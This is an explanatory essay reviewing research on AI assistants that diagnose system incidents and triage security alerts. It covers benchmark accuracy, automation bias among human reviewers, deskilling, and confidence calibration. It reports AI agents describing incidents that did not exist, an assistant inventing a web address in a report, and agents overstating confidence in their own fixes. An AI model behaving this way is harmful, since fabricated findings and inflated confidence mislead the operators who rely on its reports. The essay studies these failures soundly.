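| Joint accuracy | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineBoutique, easy faults | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| OnlineBoutique, medium faults | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| OnlineBoutique, hard faults | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| TrainTicket, easy faults | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
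| TrainTicket, medium faults | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| TrainTicket, hard faults | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Faults that are easy to diagnose often come with an explicit error message. The hard ones are performance problems and defects in the application's code, where every program may look healthy while the system slows down. The payment release, with its ever-growing cache, would be a hard one.

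Many of the correct answers also lacked the evidence to confirm them. GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis without complete evidence in 33.1% of the OnlineBoutique cases (nearly half of its correct answers there) and 29.4% of the TrainTicket cases (more than two-fifths). Wang and colleagues checked 100 such investigations by three models. In 73, the agent had stopped at an error message without tracing it to its source, and in 22 it had guessed from ambiguous evidence. Only five contained valid evidence that the scoring had missed. According to *DataTrace* (2026), the researchers who built OpenRCA's successor also found that a large share of correct answers were not properly grounded.

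In one OnlineBoutique case, response times in the product catalogue jumped from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent correctly reported an artificial delay in the code without opening the code, which contained a three-second pause. It could identify the fault partly because the benchmark gives agents a list of possible fault types. Someone repairing the catalogue would still need to find the pause, and could not tell this diagnosis from a wrong guess.

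Longer investigations can help. With Codex, GLM-5.1 gathered complete evidence in 83% of OnlineBoutique cases and 81% of TrainTicket cases, compared with 68% and 38% in a simple loop like the one in ARGUS. It processed about 2.3 times as much text on OnlineBoutique and 1.6 times as much on TrainTicket. Examples of past investigations helped less reliably. When Wang and colleagues gave three models successful investigations of similar symptoms, average accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.79 on OnlineBoutique but fell from 0.58 to 0.56 on TrainTicket. Similar symptoms can have different causes, which also weakens ARGUS's search for past incidents.

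### Packaged cases and live incidents

Alex Palcuie helps keep Anthropic's Claude models running and uses Claude to investigate when they fail. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, he complains that some benchmarks present neatly packaged problems unlike anything an engineer sees at 3 a.m.

The benchmarks remove several of the hardest parts of the job. OpenRCA gives the agent the correct 30 minutes of data, whereas an on-call engineer may not know when the trouble began. Each Cloud-OpsBench case has one fault, and the tools can always reach the evidence for it. Wang and colleagues also discarded 46 of their 800 candidate faults because they did not produce stable symptoms that an agent could diagnose. In a live incident, two things may be broken at once, logs may be missing, and colleagues may be changing the system while the agent reads from it.

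Other tests run agents in live environments, and Wang and colleagues count ORCA-bench among them. Live tests are more realistic, but the same fault can be mild in one run and severe in the next, so two agents may get different scores because they faced different problems. That makes saved cases better for comparing agents, though live tests are better for finding out how an agent copes with a changing system. Neither kind of score is a good estimate of how often an assistant will be right about a particular team's alerts.

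### Correlation mistaken for cause

Claude handled one of Palcuie's investigations better than an engineer probably would have. On New Year's Eve, one of Anthropic's models began returning server errors, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. Claude had a written guide to the company's data and to how requests move through the system. It traced the errors to a bug in image-processing code that had been running for weeks, then found that each failing request contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending these requests. Claude searched for accounts created in the same way and found around 4,000, most of which had never sent a request. It concluded that the cause was fraud.

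Palcuie would have reported a bug and not called in the account abuse team. Claude did well here because each step was a lookup with a definite answer, such as how many images a request contained or when someone created an account. It could also run far more lookups than a person on holiday duty would bother with.

Claude did much worse with a failure that happens often at Anthropic. When a language model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results in a *cache* so that it doesn't have to repeat the work for every new word. If the servers lose this cache, they have to process many prompts again, which takes a lot of computing power. On the graph, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both fall together. Each time, Claude attributed this to a rise in demand and recommended more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. Adding a note to Claude's instructions helped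 with this failure, but Claude still confused correlation with cause in other situations.

The graph is misleading because its two lines would rise together under either of two explanations. Customers may have sent more requests than the servers could handle, or the cache may have failed, so that the same customers created more work. In the payment incident, the retries could similarly look like a rush of shoppers.

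To choose between the explanations, an operator needs a measurement that would differ depending on which one is right. A rush of shoppers would increase the number of new orders, while retries would increase only the number of calls per order. A failed cache should suddenly reduce the share of work that the servers can reuse. Adding servers might relieve the load in either case, so an operator could still believe the wrong explanation after a successful fix.

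Timing is also an unreliable guide to the cause. Engineers often suspect whatever went wrong first, and Gopal and Krishnan had instructed their agent to prefer the earliest anomaly. When they removed this instruction, the agent solved 19 of 78 cases instead of 11. Their explanation is that a 30-minute window often opens with the remains of an earlier fault, which the agent mistakes for the start of the current one. This was a single run, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The agent solved 28 cases when they kept the instruction but added rules about specific faults, learned from another deployment of the same application. Knowing how a particular system fails may help an agent more than general advice about how to investigate.

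Wang and colleagues found related errors when they read failed investigations. Agents blamed the component with the most visible errors, or blamed the service that reported a database failure instead of the database itself. Some treated missing logs as a lack of evidence, although logs may be missing because a program has stopped running. Others tested a connection on the wrong port and took the failure as a sign of the incident. Some agents settled on the first plausible cause, while others kept searching after finding decisive evidence. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) identified 16 common reasoning failures across 48,000 simulated runs with six openly available models, so such mistakes are not limited to one benchmark.

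### Incidents that never happened

Every case in Cloud-OpsBench contains a fault, so the benchmark doesn't test what an agent does when nothing is wrong. This is a serious gap because most alerts that operators receive are harmless.

Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, asked four AI agents about a demonstration shop that was working normally. Two of the agents each described an incident in two of their three answers, and the other two never did. That 67% rate means little because it rests on only three questions. The study also comes from a company testing its own product, a map of causes and effects that agents can consult.

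One agent was asked for the root cause of an incident that did not exist. It found old connection errors in the checkout logs, linked them to a program that had restarted 74 minutes earlier, and presented the two as a current failure. Another agent tried to test the checkout service, but the command it needed was not installed where it was working. It concluded that checkout was not responding and described the damage to other services. It also blamed real but unrelated security-certificate errors for a problem at checkout.

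A rule that requires evidence might not prevent this, because the restart and the certificate errors were both real. Large systems always contain some errors, and an agent asked for a cause can usually find one that looks plausible. All four agents also used more computing on the healthy shop than on a broken one, in one case 7.2 times as much, perhaps because they had no clear stopping point. Teams could test an assistant by occasionally giving it old alerts that they know were harmless. They could also ask whether there is an incident before asking what caused it.

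### Why engineers trust the diagnosis more than the fix

Senja and colleagues interviewed six engineers, who all used ARGUS's diagnosis to form their first idea of what was wrong but doubted its recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it." The engineers worked at the company that helped to develop ARGUS, which may have made them judge it more favorably, but that would not explain why they trusted its diagnosis more than its fixes.

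The scores for the ten test faults show a smaller difference. Eight diagnoses were fully correct and two partly correct. Seven sets of fixes were concrete enough to carry out as written, one was partly so, and two failed. One failure was a vague list of connection checks, including a check on a system that appeared nowhere in the evidence. In the other, ARGUS correctly found that an image version did not exist, but it suggested looking for the image in Amazon's registry when the image came from Docker Hub. Two raters had given both sets of fixes full marks before an on-call engineer overruled them, which shows that a fix can look reasonable to someone who doesn't know the system.

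A fix usually depends on facts that the monitoring data does not contain. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) collected 950 public incident reports from services including Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and GitHub. Tran and colleagues gave language models a summary of each incident, without the cause or the remedy, and asked for both. The proposed remedies generally shared fewer phrases with the engineers' reports than the proposed causes did, and they tended to be generic. Tran and colleagues conclude that proposing a remedy requires knowledge of the specific system, which the symptoms don't provide. These results are weak evidence about accuracy, because the answers were scored by how closely they matched the engineers' reports in wording and meaning, and a close match can still name the wrong cause or remedy. The models also had no live data.

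In the payment incident, the memory graph and the release log record what has already happened, so they might be enough for the assistant to identify the 14:00 release as the cause. Proposing a fix also requires predicting what the system will do next, and the assistant could not tell from these records whether rolling back the release would be safe. The release might also have changed the format of stored payments, which could make the old version unable to read them, or another team might be relying on a feature in the new version.

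A wrong fix can also do more harm than a wrong diagnosis, because it may cause a second outage when an engineer carries it out, while a wrong diagnosis wastes some of the engineer's time. So it makes sense to check fixes more carefully even if ARGUS were equally accurate at both tasks. Palcuie makes an exception for easy rollbacks, and recommends undoing a suspect release and watching whether the errors fall. If they don't, the team has lost little and can rule out one explanation.

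## How suggestions change what operators decide

Operators who have read an assistant's suggestion may judge an alert differently than they would have alone. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws in code, distinguishes two kinds of error that result from automation bias, the habit of checking a machine's output too little. People make *errors of commission* when they follow incorrect advice, and *errors of omission* when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

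In the payment incident, an engineer makes an error of commission if they add servers because the assistant misclassified the retries as a rush of shoppers. An error of omission could happen at 14:25 if the assistant ranks the memory warning near the bottom of the queue and nobody opens it. Omissions are harder to catch because the engineer has no advice to doubt and may learn of the warning only after checkout slows down.

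For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. As the practitioners handed more work to the models, their concern moved from false positives to attacks they might miss by relying on a model too much. The interviews did not measure how many attacks were missed, but experiments give some support for this concern.

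### Anchoring, noise and tiredness

*Anchoring* means that the first answer people see pulls their judgement towards it, even when they check it. An engineer who has just read "not enough servers" will probably open the capacity graphs first, and those graphs often look bad in a failing system. Palcuie says that when Claude attributes a lost cache to extra demand, engineers who are new to the team immediately believe that explanation. He doubts it because he has seen the same outage many times.

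*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with advice from an AI. The estimate mattered most around a threshold of 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts moved their estimate across this threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in the other 38 (about 7% of all assessments). The AI's advice was correct in some of the 560 assessments, so experts who received wrong advice must have abandoned a right answer more than 7% of the time.

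The experts in this study committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. An operator who receives a diagnosis with the alert doesn't form their own answer first, so the AI's influence may well be stronger in operations.

Noise and tiredness should make operators more likely to accept a suggestion without checking it, because checking takes attention and both leave them with less of it. Studies in other fields support parts of this explanation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review of studies in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people skip independent checks more often under a heavy mental load. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an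 AI. They corrected fewer of the mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

The pathology experiment is less supportive. The rate of wrongly changed answers stayed at about 7% under time pressure, although the pressure seemed to make the experts' estimates less accurate when they followed bad advice.

The claim that a noisy queue, or the eighth hour of a shift, makes an analyst more likely to accept an assistant's verdict is still an inference. To test it, researchers would have to vary the noise or the hours worked while planting errors in the assistant's advice. Layman and Roden varied the noise but gave people no assistant. Even without such a test, there is reason to expect less checking in noisy queues. When nearly every alert is harmless, a "harmless" verdict is nearly always right, so people who check these verdicts seldom find an error and have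 little reason to continue.

Another weakness of much of the research on automation bias is that participants had little reason to check the suggestions. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of those that found it used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found none used experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did find bias among experts doing such tasks found much less of it.

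### Microsoft's trial of a phishing agent

Employees of a large company can report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails to the security team every week, and most are harmless. Microsoft has an AI agent that sorts these reports. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested how the agent affected 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft. Bono works for Microsoft, so the company was evaluating its own product.

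Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

- The control group of 52 received the emails in random order and saw nothing from the agent.
- The informed group of 56 received the emails that the agent called malicious first. They saw the agent's verdict on every email and could read a short explanation of it.
- The blind group of 59 received the emails in the same order as the informed group, but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

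The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes by reversing some verdicts and attaching false explanations that did not obviously conflict with the emails. For example, a malicious message that impersonated Microsoft 365 was given the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Every queue contained four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, one harmless email labeled malicious, and one malicious email labeled harmless.

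The informed group also read that, on a very large sample, about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. These rates were exactly true of the 25 emails they reviewed. Analysts earned more if they were fast and accurate. They scored four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one.

#### Where the gain in speed came from

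Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, but this figure is partly calculated. Microsoft's product closes the emails that the agent calls harmless, so analysts normally see only the others. In the trial, the informed group went through all 25. Bono took their speed and accuracy on the emails the agent called malicious and worked out what would have happened if nobody had opened the rest.

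The 6.5 figure also assumes an agent that makes no mistakes and a queue in which about 12% of emails are malicious. If 20% are malicious and the agent has the planted error rate, the gain falls to 3.1 times. In both cases, 83% of the gain came from leaving the "harmless" emails out of the queue and only 17% from the verdicts and explanations, according to a comparison with the blind group.

Most of this gain follows from the share of reported emails that are malicious. When that share is 12%, a queue containing only malicious emails yields about eight times as many per email opened as the full queue. Over the full queue, the informed analysts were not significantly faster than the control group, although they spent 53% more time on the malicious emails.

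With the planted error rate, precision would rise from 0.42 in the control group to 0.88 for analysts who see only the flagged emails, while recall would fall from 0.79 to 0.70. Bono treats the drop in recall as no loss of protection because it was not statistically significant, but a trial of this size could easily fail to detect a loss of several percentage points.

#### What analysts did with wrong verdicts

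The most useful results for oversight show how often analysts agreed with the agent when it was right and when it was wrong.

| Email and verdict | What the figures count | Informed group | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | Analyst called it malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, agent right | Analyst called it harmless | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, agent said "malicious" | Analyst wrongly called it malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
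| Malicious, agent said "harmless" | Analyst missed it | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, since when the verdict was wrong, the informed group gave the same wrong answer only slightly more often than the control group, which never saw the verdicts. Each person judged only one such email, so the comparison is between about 30 of 56 people in the informed group and 25 of 52 in the control group. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 13 percentage points lower in the informed group to 25 points higher, which is compatible with no rubber-stamping or a good deal of it.

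The analysts' response to wrong "harmless" verdicts is clearer. About 26 of the 56 informed analysts missed the attack, compared with 9 of the 52 in the control group. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with a rough interval of 12 to 46 percentage points. Some of it may come from the order of the emails, because the informed group saw these attacks after the flagged emails, while the control group saw them at random points. The blind group's results could separate the effect of the verdicts from the effect of the order, but Bono gives these miss rates only for the informed and control groups.

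The informed analysts may have kept checking the emails but raised their threshold for calling one an attack, without any loss of *d′*, which measures their ability to tell attacks from harmless emails. Among emails that the agent called harmless, the control group caught 83% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 35% of the rest, while the informed group caught 54% and wrongly flagged 14%. These rates give almost the same *d′* for both groups, about 1.3 for the control group and 1.2 for the informed group. The main difference was in the threshold, which was about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher in the informed group.

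That rise was reasonable under the rules of the trial. An analyst who believed the accuracy statement would expect 19 harmless emails for every attack among those given a "harmless" verdict, and a missed attack lost four times as many points as a false alarm. The formula for β gives 19 × ¼, or 4.75, compared with 1 for the queue as a whole. That would justify raising the threshold by more than one standard deviation, so the informed analysts were, if anything, too suspicious to maximize their scores. This calculation is rough because it treats each group as one typical person and ignores the bonus for speed.

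In a real company, a successful phishing attack can cost far more than four times as much as a wasted investigation. If it costs 19 times as much, β for the "harmless" emails returns to 1, and analysts should be as suspicious of them as the control group was. A team that rewards analysts for closing tickets quickly should expect them to accept the agent's "harmless" verdicts, whether or not they are biased.

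### Whether people should review "harmless" verdicts

The informed analysts caught 54% of the attacks hidden among the emails that the agent called harmless. Bono argues that people need not review these emails because they mostly agree with the agent anyway, but without any review the team would catch none of those attacks.

In the trial, one in 20 of the "harmless" emails was malicious, and an informed analyst would have to open about 37 of them to catch one attack. That would take about half an hour at the informed group's average of 50 seconds per email. Many companies would gladly spend that time to stop an attack the agent had missed, but catching each attack takes longer as missed attacks become rarer.

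A team could give analysts a random sample of the emails that its agent called harmless, in an ordinary queue and without the verdict, instead of having them review all of these emails with the verdict shown or none at all. The control group, which saw no verdicts, missed only 17% of the attacks that the agent called harmless. Analysts who didn't see the verdict would flag more harmless emails by mistake, since the control group did so 35% of the time, but they would catch more of the attacks in the sample. The team would also learn how often its agent is wrong, which it can't do if the agent closes these emails without review.

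Because the errors were planted, a team can learn only a limited amount about its own agent from the trial. The explanations that come with real mistakes may be easier or harder to recognize as wrong than Bono's substitutes. The analysts were also using the agent for the first time, on 25 emails, and had just read an accurate statement of its error rates. After months in which the agent was nearly always right, they might check its work less.

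### When a wrong suggestion does the most damage

Engineers who work on incidents sometimes say that bad AI predictions hurt people's performance more than good ones help it. In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, Salter (2026) quotes Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs making this point and crediting it to a conference talk. The result she describes matches that of an experiment on nurses by Morey, Rayo and Woods, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025.

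Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and test results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, its notes pointing out relevant data, both, or neither. Good performance meant rating concern higher for patients who went on to have an emergency and lower for those who did not.

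*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a study in which participants assessed patients with and without AI predictions. Participants did 53% to 67% better with the AI's most accurate predictions than without help, and 96% to 120% worse with its most misleading ones. The scores measure how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases, so a 100% drop means they no longer distinguished them at all, and a larger drop means they were more concerned about the patients who were not emergencies. Adding notes to the predictions made little difference, even when the notes pointed to data that contradicted the prediction.

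These figures support the claim for the best and worst predictions, but they don't show that the AI does harm overall. If every prediction were as good or as bad as these extremes and all cases mattered equally, the AI would lower average performance only when more than about a third of its predictions were bad. Morey, Rayo and Woods reply that averages are a poor guide in dangerous work, because one missed emergency can outweigh many small improvements.

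The imbalance probably also depends on which cases the AI gets wrong. The algorithm in the nurse experiment did poorly on cases that people handled easily on their own, so its mistakes could mislead people who would otherwise have judged correctly. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a different pattern on questions that were hard for people. Participants recruited online saw the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, with a brief explanation of each. Overall accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It improved by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were correct and did not change significantly where they were wrong.

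Bad advice did no measurable harm in that study, perhaps because participants were right only 28% of the time without the AI and so had few correct answers to abandon. Seeing two possible answers instead of one may also have helped. But participants did not get better at catching the AI's mistakes, and their final accuracy was about the same as the AI's own 37.7%.

The Microsoft trial fits the same explanation. Analysts without the agent caught 83% of the attacks that it called harmless, so its wrong verdicts could mislead analysts about many attacks they would otherwise have caught. An assistant is likely to help most with alerts that operators find difficult and to do the most harm when it is wrong about alerts they would have handled correctly. A team can identify both kinds of alert by recording how well its operators do without help.

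### What analysts use assistants for

When analysts can ask an assistant anything, they mostly want help with reading and writing. Ndichu and colleagues describe a ten-month study at one organisation, in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. The largest group of queries, 31%, were requests for help understanding or writing commands, such as a line of code that had run on someone's laptop. Another 22% were requests for help with text. About 41% of the conversations were a single exchange, so many analysts seem to have used the model to look things up.

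Thurner and colleagues found similar preferences. Their interviewees valued language models for repetitive work such as reports and summaries of known threats, but most rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. The interviewees blamed these limits more on their organisations' lack of readiness and people's tendency to rely on the tools too much than on the models themselves. Many were still keen to adopt the models, and said competitive pressure left them little choice.

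Operators can become less sceptical of a tool when it fits their work. For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) placed two doctoral students in a multinational company's security team for six months. The students worked with the analysts to build assistants for finding root causes, identifying computers on the network and writing database queries. The analysts were doubtful at first but came to use the tools regularly. Their regular use shows that the tools were useful to them, but not whether their decisions improved.

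#### A drafting assistant at a university

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of what analysts do with an assistant's verdicts. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a large university's operations centre for 14 months and built an assistant called the Companion. It has read-only access, gathers evidence on an alert and drafts the closing report. During the last four months, six experienced analysts chose to use it on 108 tickets.

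The analysts tended to accept a draft almost whole or write their own. They kept at least 95% of the draft in 59 of the 108 tickets and less than 75% in 28. A figure near 50% meant that the analyst had rewritten the report, because any two reports on the same alert share many names and addresses. Analysts sent the Companion a further message on only 17 tickets.

Operators reused at least some of the Companion's text in 98 tickets but agreed with its verdict in only 72. In 34 tickets, they deleted the recommended action and filed the report without one.

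Analysts often had context that the Companion lacked. It marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of these as harmless. Fifteen of those came from a single rule about *tunnels*, which connect a private computer to the internet through an outside service. A tunnel looks suspicious in isolation, but students at this university often set them up. In 26 tickets, analysts also deleted the Companion's statements of uncertainty before filing the report. They may have been right to delete them, but later readers will not know that there was any doubt.

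Banstola and colleagues believe their observations ease the concern about overtrust. The analysts did reject seven "malicious" verdicts outright. One analyst noticed a suspicious web address in a draft and asked where it had come from. The Companion had invented it.

However, in all seven of those outright disagreements, the analysts changed the verdict from malicious to harmless. They never changed any of the Companion's 38 "harmless" drafts to malicious. All 38 may have been correct, since real attacks are rare. But the researchers didn't independently check accuracy, and analysts in the Microsoft trial tended to accept wrong "harmless" verdicts in particular. A few simulated attacks among the tickets would have shown whether the university's analysts did the same.

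The Companion became popular only after the researchers added screenshots of each lookup. Analysts had used it on three tickets in the four weeks before the change, and were using it on 48% of the centre's tickets by the final four weeks. They trusted the screenshots because the model could write text but could not make the images. A screenshot proves that a lookup happened, but not that it was relevant. In one draft, the Companion wrongly reported that a piece of malware was on a computer because the alert had cited it as an example. It also looked the malware up in a public database, but a genuine screenshot of that page would not have shown that the malware was on the computer.

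The three heaviest users estimated that the Companion saved them 30% to 50% of their time. Such estimates are unreliable. *AI Frontiers* cites a 2025 experiment by the research group METR in which software developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer. One of the university's analysts nevertheless told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

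### Skill over months

An analyst who always has help may become less able to work without it. The human-factors researcher Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument for this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), and Kalache (2026) applies it to on-call work in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*. Automation takes over the routine tasks and leaves people with the unusual ones. But people learn how a system behaves by doing the routine tasks. So operators get less practice while their remaining work gets harder, and they need more training than before.

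Kalache predicts that AI will shorten the average incident but make the most complex ones last longer, because the engineers who take over will have become less familiar with their systems. If this happened, a team that tracked only its average recovery time would see an improvement. To detect the longer incidents, it would have to separately measure those the assistant failed to solve.

Palcuie similarly doubts that an engineer learns anything when Claude finds the error and proposes a rollback, and the engineer approves it and it works. Junior engineers lose the easy incidents they would have practised on, so they may be unprepared for a serious one. Senior engineers lose practice too, along with a strong reason to repair the underlying fault, because the agent deals with alerts that would otherwise have woken them at night.

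Some evidence suggests that people learn little from answers they did not work out themselves. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which people who had fluent help from a language model felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. Most direct measurements of skill after months of working with an AI come from medicine, and their results conflict.

#### Evidence from colonoscopy

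In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths that could become cancer. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations at four Polish centres before and after doctors started using such a system. In the three months before, doctors found at least one *adenoma*, a common type of growth, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI, Scientific American reports. HMP Global Learning Network puts the 95% interval for this fall at 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

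According to The Hospitalist, each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers used existing records instead of running an experiment, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as which patients were examined without the AI.

A newer trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

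| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps while they had the AI. After it was removed, they did not do significantly better than at the start. This comparison adjusted for differences between the doctors but not between their patients. The AI helped the doctors without measurably teaching them, which is close to Palcuie's worry about the engineer who approves a rollback. Some of the doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting effect.

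The experienced doctors hardly changed after the AI was removed. Their odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the odds before removal (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate for adenomas was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, so both studies are consistent with a small loss of skill. The Norwegian study has the advantage of planned phases, which the Polish comparison lacked, but six doctors are too few to settle the question.

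On-call engineers may lose more skill than these doctors. A doctor using AI still practises by moving the camera and watching the screen throughout the examination, whereas an engineer who reads a finished diagnosis skips the search. The evidence on engineers and security analysts consists of opinions and anecdotes, so this is a concern rather than a finding.

#### Drills and practice without the assistant

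Bainbridge recommended that operators regularly take control themselves and rehearse failures in simulators. Kalache points to US airlines, whose captains must return for training or a test every six months. An engine shuts down in flight less than once in 100,000 hours, so many pilots will experience this failure only in a simulator. Kalache's employer, Rootly, has worked with a company that sells simulated outages. In these, an engineer takes command while a failing online shop produces alerts and colleagues played by AI demand answers.

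Kalache has a commercial interest in such exercises, but his argument against relying on explanations alone is a good one. An engineer who reads a list of every step an assistant took may pick up a few ideas, but people learn to diagnose faults by doing it. The less experienced doctors in Norway provide a little evidence for this, since months of watching the AI point out polyps did not make them measurably better at finding polyps themselves.

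Operators can also practice during ordinary work. A team could have them handle some low-severity alerts without the assistant, or write down their own diagnosis before they open the assistant's. Both methods would take longer, so they are unsuitable for urgent alerts. Easy alerts are the best choice for new staff, who would otherwise never see them. If the team keeps the unaided diagnoses and compares them with the real causes, it can also tell whether its operators' skill is declining, which a survey of their opinions would not show.

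The benefits of AI assistance may justify some loss of skill. Palcuie hopes that engineers who no longer handle routine incidents will have time to prevent whole classes of incidents. He describes a colleague, two or three months into the job and not yet trained for on-call work, who used Claude to find the cause of a crash before Palcuie had read two pages of logs. One of the university's analysts said that the Companion freed time to look more deeply into each ticket.

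The tradeoff is worse when the assistant can fail at the same time as the system it monitors. Palcuie's job includes repairing Claude when it is down, and he has to do that without Claude's help. A team in a similar position should run some of its drills with the assistant switched off.

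## Measuring and showing how confident a suggestion should be

Engineers need to know how far to trust an assistant's stated confidence in a diagnosis. *Calibration* is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the assistant is right, so a calibrated assistant is right about 90% of the time when it states 90%. *Discrimination* is how consistently the assistant gives right diagnoses higher confidence than wrong ones. An assistant that is right 64% of the time and marks every diagnosis "64%" is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its figures don't help engineers decide which diagnoses to doubt.

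### A worked case of 100 diagnoses

Suppose a team has confirmed the causes of 100 incidents and compares them with what its assistant proposed.

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Fraction right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of diagnoses in each group:

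(0.5 × 0.20) + (0.3 × 0.10) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.14.

The *Brier score* is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A right diagnosis at 90% adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81, so the first group adds 35 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 = 12.5. The other two groups add 7.5 and 5. Dividing the total of 25 by the 100 diagnoses gives a score of 0.25, which is the same score an assistant would get by marking every diagnosis "50%".

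The team could correct the figures by replacing 90% with 70%, 70% with 60%, and 50% with 55%. The calibration error would fall to zero, but the Brier score would only improve to 0.227, compared with 0.230 for marking every diagnosis "64%", the overall fraction right. The correction helps so little because the assistant discriminates poorly. If the team picks one right and one wrong diagnosis at random, the right one has the higher figure only 57% of the time, counting ties as half. This measure, called the AUROC, is 50% for random figures and 100% for perfect discrimination.

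### Asking the model

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this on 100 difficult programming tasks. One agent wrote a fix, and a second agent using the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Fixes that worked | AUROC |
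|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The estimates were far too high and hardly separated good fixes from bad ones. Agents that saw only the task and the existing code, before anyone had written a fix, separated them slightly better in all three cases, but the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. A fluent diagnosis might reassure an engineer in the same way. All three models have newer successors, which may judge themselves better.

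Asking Claude for an estimate partway through the work didn't help much either. Its average confidence fell from 58% at the one-quarter point to 17% at three-quarters. It fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed, so a team would have gained little by calling in a person whenever confidence dropped.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But the instruction lowered GPT's estimates for good and bad fixes almost equally. A statistical correction that matched the original estimates to the observed success rate cut the error to 0.01 without improving GPT's ability to distinguish them. Claude and Gemini seemed better at telling good fixes from bad when they looked for bugs, although 100 tasks were too few to confirm this.

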